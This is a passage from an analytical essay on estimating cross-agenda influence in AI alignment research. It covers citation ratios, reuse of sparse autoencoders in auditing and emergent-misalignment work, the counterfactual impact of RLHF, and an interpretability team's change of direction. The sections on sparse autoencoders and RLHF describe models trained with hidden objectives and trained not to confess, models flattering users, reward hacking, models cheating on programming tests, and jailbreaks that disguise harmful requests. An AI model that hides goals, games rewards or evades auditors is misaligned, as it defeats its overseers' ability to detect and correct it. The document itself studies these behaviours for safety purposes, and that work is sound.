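expected(i, j) = (citations made by i × citations received by j) / all citations.

The expected count is what the count would be if every agenda spread its citations across the field in the same proportions. The table below applies the formula to invented citation counts for three agendas. Rows are the citing agendas, columns are the cited ones, and expected counts are in brackets.

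| | Interpretability | Auditing | Human feedback | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 240 (108) | 10 (30) | 50 (162) | 300 |
| Auditing | 60 (72) | 60 (20) | 80 (108) | 200 |
| Human feedback | 60 (180) | 30 (50) | 410 (270) | 500 |
| Total received | 360 | 100 | 540 | 1,000 |

Auditing papers and human feedback papers each cite interpretability papers 60 times, but auditing papers make far fewer citations overall, so fewer of their citations would be expected to go to interpretability. The ratio of observed to expected citations is 60/72, or 0.83, for auditing and 60/180, or 0.33, for human feedback. Relative to expectation, auditing papers cite interpretability two and a half times as heavily.

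Unlike co-authorship, the citations in the table also have a direction. Interpretability papers cite auditing papers only 10 times, against an expected 30, so citation between the two is lopsided.

All the ratios between different agendas are below 1 because researchers mostly cite their own agenda, so 1 is a poor threshold for deciding whether a transfer is large. Comparing these ratios with one another, or following one of them over time, is more informative.

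### Five corrections

The first correction is for age, because papers can only cite earlier work and agendas grow at different times. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. If most auditing papers are recent, comparing their citations with a field-wide average is misleading, because that average includes the years when interpretability dominated.

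The remedy is to compute the expected number for each year of citing papers and add up the results. Suppose that early papers in the example made 400 of the 1,000 citations. Auditing made 20 of those 400, and interpretability received 200. Later papers made the other 600, of which auditing made 180 and interpretability received 160. The totals are the same as before, but the expected number is now

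20 × 200/400 + 180 × 160/600 = 10 + 48 = 58.

The ratio rises from 0.83 to 1.03 (60/58). Recent papers have also had less time to be cited, so it would help to count only citations from, say, the first year after publication.

Agenda size can still distort the ratio, even though the formula adjusts for it. In *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), one evaluation agenda has 34 papers and another has 5. For small agendas, the expected number of citations in a cell might be 2. If citations were independent, such a cell would have 4 or more by chance, giving a ratio of at least 2, about one time in seven. Real citations are less independent, because one paper with a long related-work section can supply all the citations in a cell. Researchers could count citing papers instead of citations, merge the smallest agendas, and leave cells blank when the expected number is very low.

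When papers belong to several agendas, the usual solution is to divide their citations. A paper in two agendas that cites a paper in three contributes one sixth of a citation to each of the six cells. Recalculating the table without such papers is also useful. If the ratio for auditing and interpretability then falls sharply, the link between the two agendas comes mostly from papers that belong to both.

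Shared authors are harder to account for, because a researcher who has worked on both agendas will cite their own earlier papers, and those citations may reflect habit more than influence. Suppose that 24 of auditing's 60 citations to interpretability go to papers that share an author with the citing paper, as do 80 of the citations within interpretability, 20 within auditing and 110 within human feedback. Removing all of them lowers the pooled ratio from 0.83 to 0.69. But some transfers happen because researchers carry knowledge between agendas, so removing their self-citations may also discard evidence of real transfers. Anyone publishing the ratio should therefore give both figures.

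Citation databases generally leave out forum posts, which affects some agendas more than others. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv, so a table built only from papers would make theoretical agendas look more isolated than they are. It might also miss changes of direction, because someone who wants to persuade colleagues to abandon a line of work may write a post instead of a paper.

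Hyperlinks can fill part of this gap. Arb Research already used links between forum posts to find critiques of agendas, and an estimator could treat a link in a post as a citation. But people link more casually than they cite, so the estimator would need to calculate expected numbers separately for posts and papers.

Even a corrected table would count citations, most of which authors say had little influence on their work. The ratio can also hide a change of direction, because it adjusts for the size of each agenda. Suppose a discouraging result led half of the auditing researchers in the example to switch to human feedback and cite as that agenda does. Auditing would then make 100 citations instead of 200, but its ratio for interpretability would move only from 0.83 to 0.88. The loss would show mainly in the row totals, so these need to be published by year too.

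## Sparse autoencoders: counting the reuse of a technique

Interpretability researchers built sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside language models. Researchers in other agendas have since used them to look for hidden goals and to explain why fine-tuned models misbehave. These uses are fairly easy to count because the technique has a distinctive name. How much the technique changed the research is harder to estimate, because a simpler method often does about as well.

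### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Reading these one by one is not very informative, because a single neuron (one position in the list) often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons.

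A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover those directions. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Here f typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the latents, so it pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest latents. The list of latents can be very long. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 latents for every activation, or 73,728 for a fairly small model.

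Ideally, each latent stands for one concept. To identify it, researchers show another language model the passages that activate the latent most strongly and ask what the passages have in common. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) mentions "Arabic text" as an early example. Each latent also has a direction in the model's activations. To test whether the latent affects behaviour, researchers can add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering.

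### Uses in other agendas

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Human auditors can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one investigation, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks.

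The imported tools therefore contributed hypotheses. Anthropic says that interpretability tools and a search over the training data were key to winning, but we can't tell from this how much sparse autoencoders contributed on their own. The agents also came from a collaboration between Anthropic's alignment science and interpretability teams, so an estimator could count this as either a transfer or a joint project.

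The technique did more of the work in OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wanted to know what changes inside GPT-4o when fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code makes it misbehave generally. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, using pre-training text.
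2. Apply it to the model before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. Rank the 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose.
3. Steer the model with each of 1,000 high-ranking latents. Keep the 10 that most strongly control misalignment without making more than 10% of responses incoherent.
4. Interpret those 10 from the texts that activate them most.

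The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the researchers' ordinary tests showed a problem. But one of the paper's other findings did not require an autoencoder. Training on 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

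In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then traced the features to a sample of a million web documents and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. They were asking where persona features come from, a question that depends on an earlier proposal that such features explain the misalignment. Reusing a technique can therefore also change the direction of research.

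A smaller example comes from learning from human feedback. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find which features of responses predict people's preferences in feedback data. Movva and colleagues found, among other things, that people often preferred toxic responses.

### A procedure for tracking adoption

An estimator who wanted to count such uses across the literature could work in four steps.

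1. **Find mentions in full text.** Search for "sparse autoencoder", for relatives such as "transcoder" and "crosscoder", and for the names of released autoencoders such as Gemma Scope. This will catch hidden citations, but it misses unpublished work and any paper that builds on a finding without naming the method behind it.
2. **Separate use from mention.** Count a paper only if its researchers ran an autoencoder and reported what they got. This misses teams that tried one and gave up, as well as teams that changed their plans after reading about one.
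3. **Classify each use.** Call it central if a main result depends on it, supporting if it adds evidence to a result that has other support, and baseline if the researchers ran it mainly to compare methods. A single label misses variation within a paper.
4. **Check code and released weights.** See whether the paper's code loads an autoencoder, and whose. This can reveal uses that the text leaves out, but it misses companies' private code. Download counts are a poor substitute, since someone can download an autoencoder and never use it.

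The first step also requires deciding what counts as a sparse autoencoder. Peng and colleagues include transcoders, which use one layer's activations to construct a later layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues treat transcoders as a related approach and did not test them.

The fourth step would work well for Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who used autoencoders that the company Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B. They used them in *AuditBench*, a set of models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools. If the step relied on downloads, it would miss Wang and colleagues, who trained their own autoencoders.

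The table classifies five uses. One is in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour.

| Work | Role of the sparse autoencoder | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Identified latents that control misalignment | Central |
| Vetter and colleagues | Identified features to steer and trace to web text | Central |
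| Anthropic's auditing agents | One kind of tool among several | Supporting |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 12 tools under comparison | Baseline |
| Karvonen and colleagues | One of three tools under comparison | Baseline |

These labels are debatable. Someone who took "key to winning" literally might call the third use central, so it would be sensible to have two people classify each paper and report how often they agree. The third step is still worthwhile because a count that stopped at the second would record five adoptions, even though the researchers in both baseline cases found that sparse autoencoders helped little or not at all.

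### Compared with the best alternative

Even when a technique is central to a result, its counterfactual effect is small if the best alternative available at the time would have worked nearly as well. The persona work had several alternatives. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists 2025 studies that reached similar conclusions by different methods. In one, Soligo and colleagues found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in their activations. Wang and colleagues also had a source for the persona idea that didn't require an autoencoder, because some of their misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought. Researchers would probably have reached a persona account without autoencoders, though perhaps later and with less detail about the individual features.

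Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, directly measured the gain from sparse autoencoders over alternatives for one task, probing (for example, detecting whether a headline ran on the front page). Kantamneni and Engels explain the design in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. For each of 113 datasets, the team trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, chose the best one on validation data and scored it on test data. They then repeated the process with probes built on sparse autoencoders added to the options. The change in test score measures what a practitioner would gain from the extra tool.

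They expected the gain to appear where ordinary probes struggle, so they tried scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes gave no advantage in any of the four settings.

Their results also show how much an estimate can depend on what a technique is compared with. The autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets at first, and on 19.6% once they could combine information from all the words in a passage. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last word. When they could also use every word, the autoencoder probes won on only 8.7% of datasets, less than half the earlier figure.

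In another test, the autoencoders helped researchers find faults in datasets, such as ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical". Ordinary probes could find the same faults, but Kantamneni and Engels say that finding them was considerably easier with the autoencoder and its existing software. So the autoencoders saved researchers time, with almost no gain in performance.

One commenter objected that the experiment used the same layer of the model for every task. A concept might be easy to find in a different layer, and ordinary probes cope better with a poor choice of layer because they can combine many weakly relevant signals. Another commenter agreed that this somewhat favours ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference.

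### Do the latents match real features?

Korznikov and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether the latents correspond to the features that produced the activations. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

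When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version with equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a closely related type recovered 3 out of 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and how many it finds depends heavily on its type.

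The researchers also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the best restricted version isn't very random. It lets each latent's direction move until its cosine similarity to the starting direction falls to 0.8. This leaves a lot of freedom, since a direction of length 1 can have a learned component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 perpendicular to the starting direction. In one comparison, this version explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for a normal autoencoder and 58% for a version with completely fixed directions.

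Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising evaluation methods, not rejecting sparse autoencoders. Their work doesn't undermine the persona results much either, because Wang and colleagues tested their latents by steering, and a direction that turns misbehaviour up and down is useful whether or not it matches a true feature. Still, the search by Wang and colleagues would be worth repeating with fixed random directions, because if some of 2.1 million random directions worked equally well, training the autoencoder would have contributed little.

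### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results for sparse autoencoders on probing and steering come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want. Many methods can detect or promote a known concept, and an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction puts it at a disadvantage. It is more useful for producing a long list of candidate concepts when researchers don't know what to look for. Errors matter less there, because researchers can test each candidate without the autoencoder.

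The argument fits the persona work well, since Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million latents and no particular persona in mind. But the evidence is mixed on whether autoencoders are better at discovery than the alternatives. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues looked for differences between models' outputs. Their autoencoder method found larger differences than two methods that asked a language model to propose some, and it cost less. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues concluded that a simple language-model method can compete with an autoencoder at this task. Neither comparison settles the persona case, where the researchers compared internal activations instead of outputs.

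### Giving auditors different tools

AuditBench allows this kind of comparison for auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran each condition 16 times per model.

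With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case that the researchers picked out. The model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws, and the autoencoder's latents pointed the agent towards AI policy.

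| Tool, in addition to chat | Successful runs out of 16 | Autoencoder's advantage, in runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 | — |
| Activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) | 14 | −6 |
| Automated prefilling (forcing the first words of a response) | 15 | −7 |
| Automated text completion | 15 | −7 |

The success rate with the autoencoder was 44 percentage points higher than with chat alone and 44 points lower than with the best alternative. The right comparison depends on which tools were available at the time. An auditor in early 2025 could not have chosen activation oracles or the automated tools, which are newer than sparse autoencoders, so the 44-point increase over chat alone is closer to the counterfactual effect at that time. Both figures are rough, since a success rate of 50% over 16 runs has a standard error of about 12 points.

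Hidden behaviours that researchers plant by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find with interpretability tools, so Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another AI model read the original transcript and estimated how likely such an edit was to change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it was given a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a third tool that describes activations in words. The result held with predictor models from three companies and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools.

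This test excluded steering, because a predictor that could intervene on the model might come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Steering was essential to how Wang and colleagues used their autoencoder, so the result is less relevant to that use than to company audits that involve reading activations. In a blog post on the same work, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, but that most of those case studies include no check of what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. A count of adoptions would include these uses, although nobody can generally tell how much they added.

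### What a comparison with and without the tool leaves out

An experiment like AuditBench is the most direct way to estimate how much a reused technique changes results, because researchers can compare runs with and without the tool while keeping the agent, the target model and the question the same. They can also repeat the experiment many times, since an agent in a new run doesn't remember the answer. Citations and adoption counts don't show what would have happened without the tool.

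However, the estimate applies to a particular user. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder surfaced a good clue, a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more skilled auditor might have gained more from the same output. How well researchers package a tool matters too. Text completion did no better than chat until Sheshadri and colleagues automated it, after which it was the best tool they tested.

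The experiment also removes one tool and leaves all the others in place. Without sparse autoencoders, interpretability researchers would have spent those years on something else and might have built activation oracles sooner. A tool comparison can't account for that adjustment, so it repeats the mistake from the bednet example.

Finally, the experimenter decides what the agent investigates, so the result can't include any effect on which questions researchers choose. For example, it would leave out the role sparse autoencoders played in leading Vetter and colleagues to ask where persona features come from. Negative results can also change what researchers work on. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their autoencoder probes added nothing to test scores, and according to Peng and colleagues, that finding was part of the reason Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave sparse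 autoencoders lower priority.

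## Learning from human feedback: what would have happened without it

Nobody can rerun the past decade of alignment research without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Estimates of how much RLHF changed other agendas therefore depend on who else would have developed it, and when. The people best placed to know disagree, and several of them have a stake in the answer.

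### How the method works

A typical version has four steps:

1. Start with a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune it first on good answers written by people.
2. Have the model write two or more answers to the same prompt, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices: P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%.
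4. Adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The aim is to maximise the average of r(answer) − β × drift, where drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the penalty for moving.

The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, which makes the method practical. But the language model may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

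### Uptake in other alignment agendas

Constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic, is the clearest case of technique reuse. It keeps the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but an AI model guided by a list of written principles makes many of the comparisons in step 2.

The link to scalable oversight is older. This agenda looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. One proposal is debate, in which models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Another is recursive reward modelling, in which trained AI assistants help people to evaluate the next system. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, wanted to pursue such ideas before he started that work. Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements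 was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. He worked on RLHF partly to change that. Scalable oversight researchers therefore helped to build the method their agenda later used, and an estimator could reasonably treat the work as one programme instead of a transfer between two.

Researchers also disagree about how much scalable oversight gained from RLHF. Christiano says that debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on it. But Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in his retrospective post *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) that, to a first approximation, the promised next step "never came". He knows of two attempts at more principled work on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went very far. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that researchers needed the simple method first as a baseline, because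 without it they could not tell whether an apparent success for debate came from the debate or just from training on human judgements.

RLHF gave researchers working on reward hacking something to study. In a follow-up project on summarising text, the OpenAI team measured how the summaries got worse as the language model was optimised harder against the reward model. A commenter on Ngo's post reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is sceptical of most practical alignment plans, was happy that the team had foreseen this failure and measured it. RLHF's counterfactual effect on the study of misbehaviour in general is less clear. Another commenter, on Christiano's post, notes that Anthropic found much the same worrying behaviours in large models not trained with RLHF.

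RLHF may also have removed the reason for some research. Christiano thinks that a lot of earlier alignment work was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback. If he is right, RLHF's success should have led people to drop those projects, which would be a change of direction. He doesn't name the projects in the post, and a count of papers that use RLHF would not include them.

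### Would someone else have developed it?

Christiano thinks RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", though he gives no date in his post. He argues that companies would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He believes that John Schulman's team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. If nobody had adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. In his view, the benefit of working on it early was that researchers could start sooner on whatever came next.

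One person replied that if others would have done the work anyway, then doing it for the sake of alignment made no difference. Christiano answered that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anything has is to make things happen sooner and in a different way. That seems right, so a natural way to measure the effect in this case is by how much sooner the work happened.

The most detailed objections came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared. In the discussion below it, he pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He did not accept Schulman as an independent case either, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He also recalled that people who worked on RLHF had earlier defended it by saying that it probably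 wouldn't happen without them. (Christiano said that he had never believed this.)

They also disagreed about how good the substitute would have been. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved badly in early 2023 and which one outsider guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Sydney was only one product, so its bad behavior is weak evidence about the best available alternative. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

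Christiano made the argument most relevant to alignment. He says most follow-up work to RLHF started working well only with models later than GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a small version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Getting RLHF early therefore did little for agendas that couldn't use it yet, and researchers could have waited for someone else to develop it while they worked on approaches that suited smaller models.

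The participants quantified only one part of the dispute, ChatGPT's effect on AI progress. Habryka began with an estimate of $10 billion in extra investment, which Christiano called unreasonable. Habryka was comparing this with a total of $200–500 billion, and once that was clear, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1–4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. They still disagreed, but by much less than their first exchange suggested.

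### The charge of motivated reasoning

Ngo argues that AI companies encouraged "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals". The past could have gone many ways, so someone who wants to justify a project can focus on the ones that make it look good. He considers Christiano's retrospective defensive, and notes that its original version did not mention ChatGPT.

Ngo's best evidence is that three organisations developed systems like ChatGPT in 2022, and that people who described themselves as motivated by alignment were deeply involved in all three. Ngo says they justified their work partly by arguing that someone else would do it anyway, when that person was most likely another researcher making the same argument. Each group's individual effect could then be close to zero, because another group would have done the same work, even if their joint effect was large.

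A commenter on the post calls one version of this error accounting fraud, in which people count the good effects of their work as counterfactual but not the bad ones. A simple check is to use the same delay for both. A researcher who claims that RLHF gave alignment a two-year head start but brought chatbots forward by only a few weeks needs to explain the difference. Christiano's explanation is that RLHF was not yet commercially important when he worked on it. But that explanation limits the benefit to what alignment researchers did with RLHF in those early years, when by his own account most of the follow-up work didn't succeed.

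Other readers told Ngo that he had to weigh the benefits as well as the harms. He replied that these counterfactuals are too hard to evaluate reliably, and proposed treating appeals to them as rationalisation unless the person had shown a lot of integrity. That would rule out most estimates of counterfactual impact, including unflattering ones. His other proposal, that people state the beliefs behind their decisions in advance and acknowledge when events disprove them, is more useful here. For example, a team could write down when it expects a competitor to develop the same method, and others could check the prediction later.

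### Expressing the disagreement in months

Suppose a receiving agenda needs both the method and sufficiently capable models. It reaches a result at

T = max(M, C) + w,

where M is the date on which the method is ready, C is the date on which capable enough models exist, and w is the time the research takes. The acceleration is T(without) − T(with).

In this invented example, RLHF for language models is ready in January 2020. A study of reward hacking can start immediately, but a debate experiment needs models that don't exist until January 2023. Ana thinks good substitutes for RLHF were nearly ready, and Ben doubts it.

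| When the method arrives without the early work | Delay to reward hacking study | Delay to debate experiment | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, from a group already close to it | 6 months | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| January 2022, from a company that wants a better chatbot | 24 months | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| January 2024, after years of cruder methods | 48 months | 12 months | 10% | 50% |

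Ana's expected acceleration is about 17 months for the reward hacking study and 1 month for the debate experiment. Ben's figures are 34 and 6 months. Both expect a much smaller effect on the debate experiment because it would have spent most of the delay waiting for better models anyway. The table also shows that, to agree, they would have to settle whether anybody was close in 2020 and how long companies would have put up with cruder methods.

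Measuring the effect in months of delay works poorly if the substitute for learning from human feedback would have led researchers to different questions. If imitating good dialogues had worked well enough, researchers might never have trained reward models for chatbots, and so might never have studied how chatbots exploit them.

### Independent work at about the same time

If a group with no connection to OpenAI had produced the same method six months later, Ben would have to move most of his probability to the top row. Six months would be only a rough estimate of the delay, since the later group might have learned from the earlier publication or slowed down after it.

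The developers of the three 2022 systems were not independent, so the systems don't provide this kind of evidence. DeepMind's system, Sparrow, used RLHF and appeared before ChatGPT, so Habryka was wrong if he meant that no other company had the method. But Geoffrey Irving, who led Sparrow's development, had previously run OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying he had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy. It is hard to know what DeepMind would have done without Irving, but Hassabis's remark suggests it was not about to develop RLHF on its own.

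The delay also depends on whose work the estimator removes. Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That estimate covers only him, and his colleagues would have carried on without him. Removing the whole source agenda also removes the work of Irving and the researchers who left for Anthropic, so the delay to RLHF would probably be much longer.

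### A statistical stand-in

Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *CAUSALCITE*, estimate a counterfactual without asking anyone. Their method uses a matched comparison, in which similar papers that lacked an influence stand in for what would have happened without it. For an earlier paper a and a follow-up paper b that cites it, they proceed as follows:

1. Start with the 206 million papers in the Semantic Scholar database. Exclude every paper that descends from a, meaning that it cites a directly or through a chain of citations.
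2. Keep the papers published in the same year as b, and use a keyword search to find the 100 closest to it.
3. Delete claims about performance, such as percentages, from the titles and abstracts. Convert the remaining text into lists of numbers and measure how similar each paper's list is to b's.
4. Take up to 10 of the most similar papers and average their citations, giving more weight to the closer matches.

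The pairwise causal impact of a on b is

PCI(a, b) = y_b − Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = mᵢ/Σmⱼ,

where y is the base-10 logarithm of a paper's citation count and m is its similarity to b. For example, suppose b has 1,000 citations, so y_b = 3. To keep the arithmetic short, use three matches: two with 100 citations and a similarity of 0.8, and one with 1,000 citations and a similarity of 0.4. Their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the stand-in has a value of 2.2, or about 158 citations. The impact is 0.8, which means that b has about 6.3 times as many citations as its stand-in.

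Kumar and colleagues average this figure over a sample of follow-up papers to get the average causal impact, then multiply by the number of follow-up papers to get the total. Widely cited techniques therefore still tend to have higher totals. In the earlier invented example, 40 papers reused a technique and 3 cited a negative result. If the average impact were 0.1 for the technique and 0.5 for the negative result, their totals would be 4 and 1.5.

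Kumar and colleagues tested their measure on a dataset of about 1,000 papers derived from the work of Zhu and colleagues. They report that it predicts experts' judgements of influence better than citation counts and earlier metrics do. They also find that it correlates more strongly than citations with test-of-time awards, which conferences give to older papers that have proved important. These results suggest that it is a better measure of recognised importance, but they can't show that the counterfactual is right, because neither the experts nor the award committees observed a world without the paper. Their third finding is that scores are more even across subfields of AI. This follows partly from how the measure is constructed, because computer vision papers get more citations than language papers, but so do the vision papers used to estimate their counterfactuals.

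### What matching cannot measure for RLHF

CausalCite estimates a paper's effect on the success of follow-up papers. If RLHF led a team to study reward hacking instead of game theory, the method would compare the team's paper with other papers on reward hacking to estimate whether building on RLHF increased its citations. It would not measure RLHF's effect on the team's choice of topic.

Kumar and colleagues treat the research area as a confounder, a cause of both the influence and the citations, which an estimator should hold fixed. But if the earlier paper changed the research area, the area is a mediator, a step through which the influence acts. They warn that holding a mediator fixed blocks the effect being measured. They delete performance claims for this reason, but deleting the topic too would leave nothing to match on.

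Matching works worst for a method that nearly everyone adopted. By the early 2020s, a typical paper on training chatbots cited the original RLHF work, directly or through other papers, so step 1 excludes it. The remaining papers are probably about something else, or used RLHF without citing any of that work. The formula also doesn't penalise bad matches, because the weights always add up to 1. Ten papers with a similarity of 0.3 would each get a weight of 0.1, and so would ten papers with a similarity of 0.9.

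RLHF may have affected the citation counts of even closely matched papers. If it drew attention away from rival methods, papers on those methods have fewer citations than they otherwise would, and the estimate is too high. If it brought more readers to the whole field, the matched papers gained citations too, and the estimate is too low.

Someone making the estimate could reduce the problem by looking only at the first two or three years, when many comparable papers still didn't use RLHF. But most of the early users worked at or near OpenAI, and their papers might have attracted more citations than the comparable ones whatever method they used.

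## An interpretability team changes direction

During 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and began choosing problems that bear directly on making AI safe. The team published its reasons, so outsiders can examine this change in more detail than most such changes. Its reasons for stopping the old work came mainly from within interpretability research, but other agendas seem to have had more influence on its choice of new problems.

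### From autoencoders to practical problems

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into parts that people can try to interpret. They judged each new version by how accurately it rebuilt the activations from a small number of active latents. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he learned little from the first half of 2024. The team could improve the score without finding out whether the technique was useful.

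They then tried a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, tested whether autoencoders help to detect users who want a model to do something harmful:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts, and disguise some of them. A jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals, can make a harmful request look innocent. Other additions make alarming text harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contains.
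2. Train ordinary linear probes on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Also train sparse probes, which can use only a few autoencoder latents (from one to 50).
3. Test both kinds on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training data.

The linear probe did better than the sparse probes on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe with few latents has less room to learn accidental patterns. On unfamiliar data, the linear probe had a 0.999 chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Sparse probes with at least five latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalised less well. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

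The comparison slightly favoured the linear probes. While inspecting the latents, the researchers noticed that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. They removed such differences before the comparison, which helped both kinds of probe. They think they could have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

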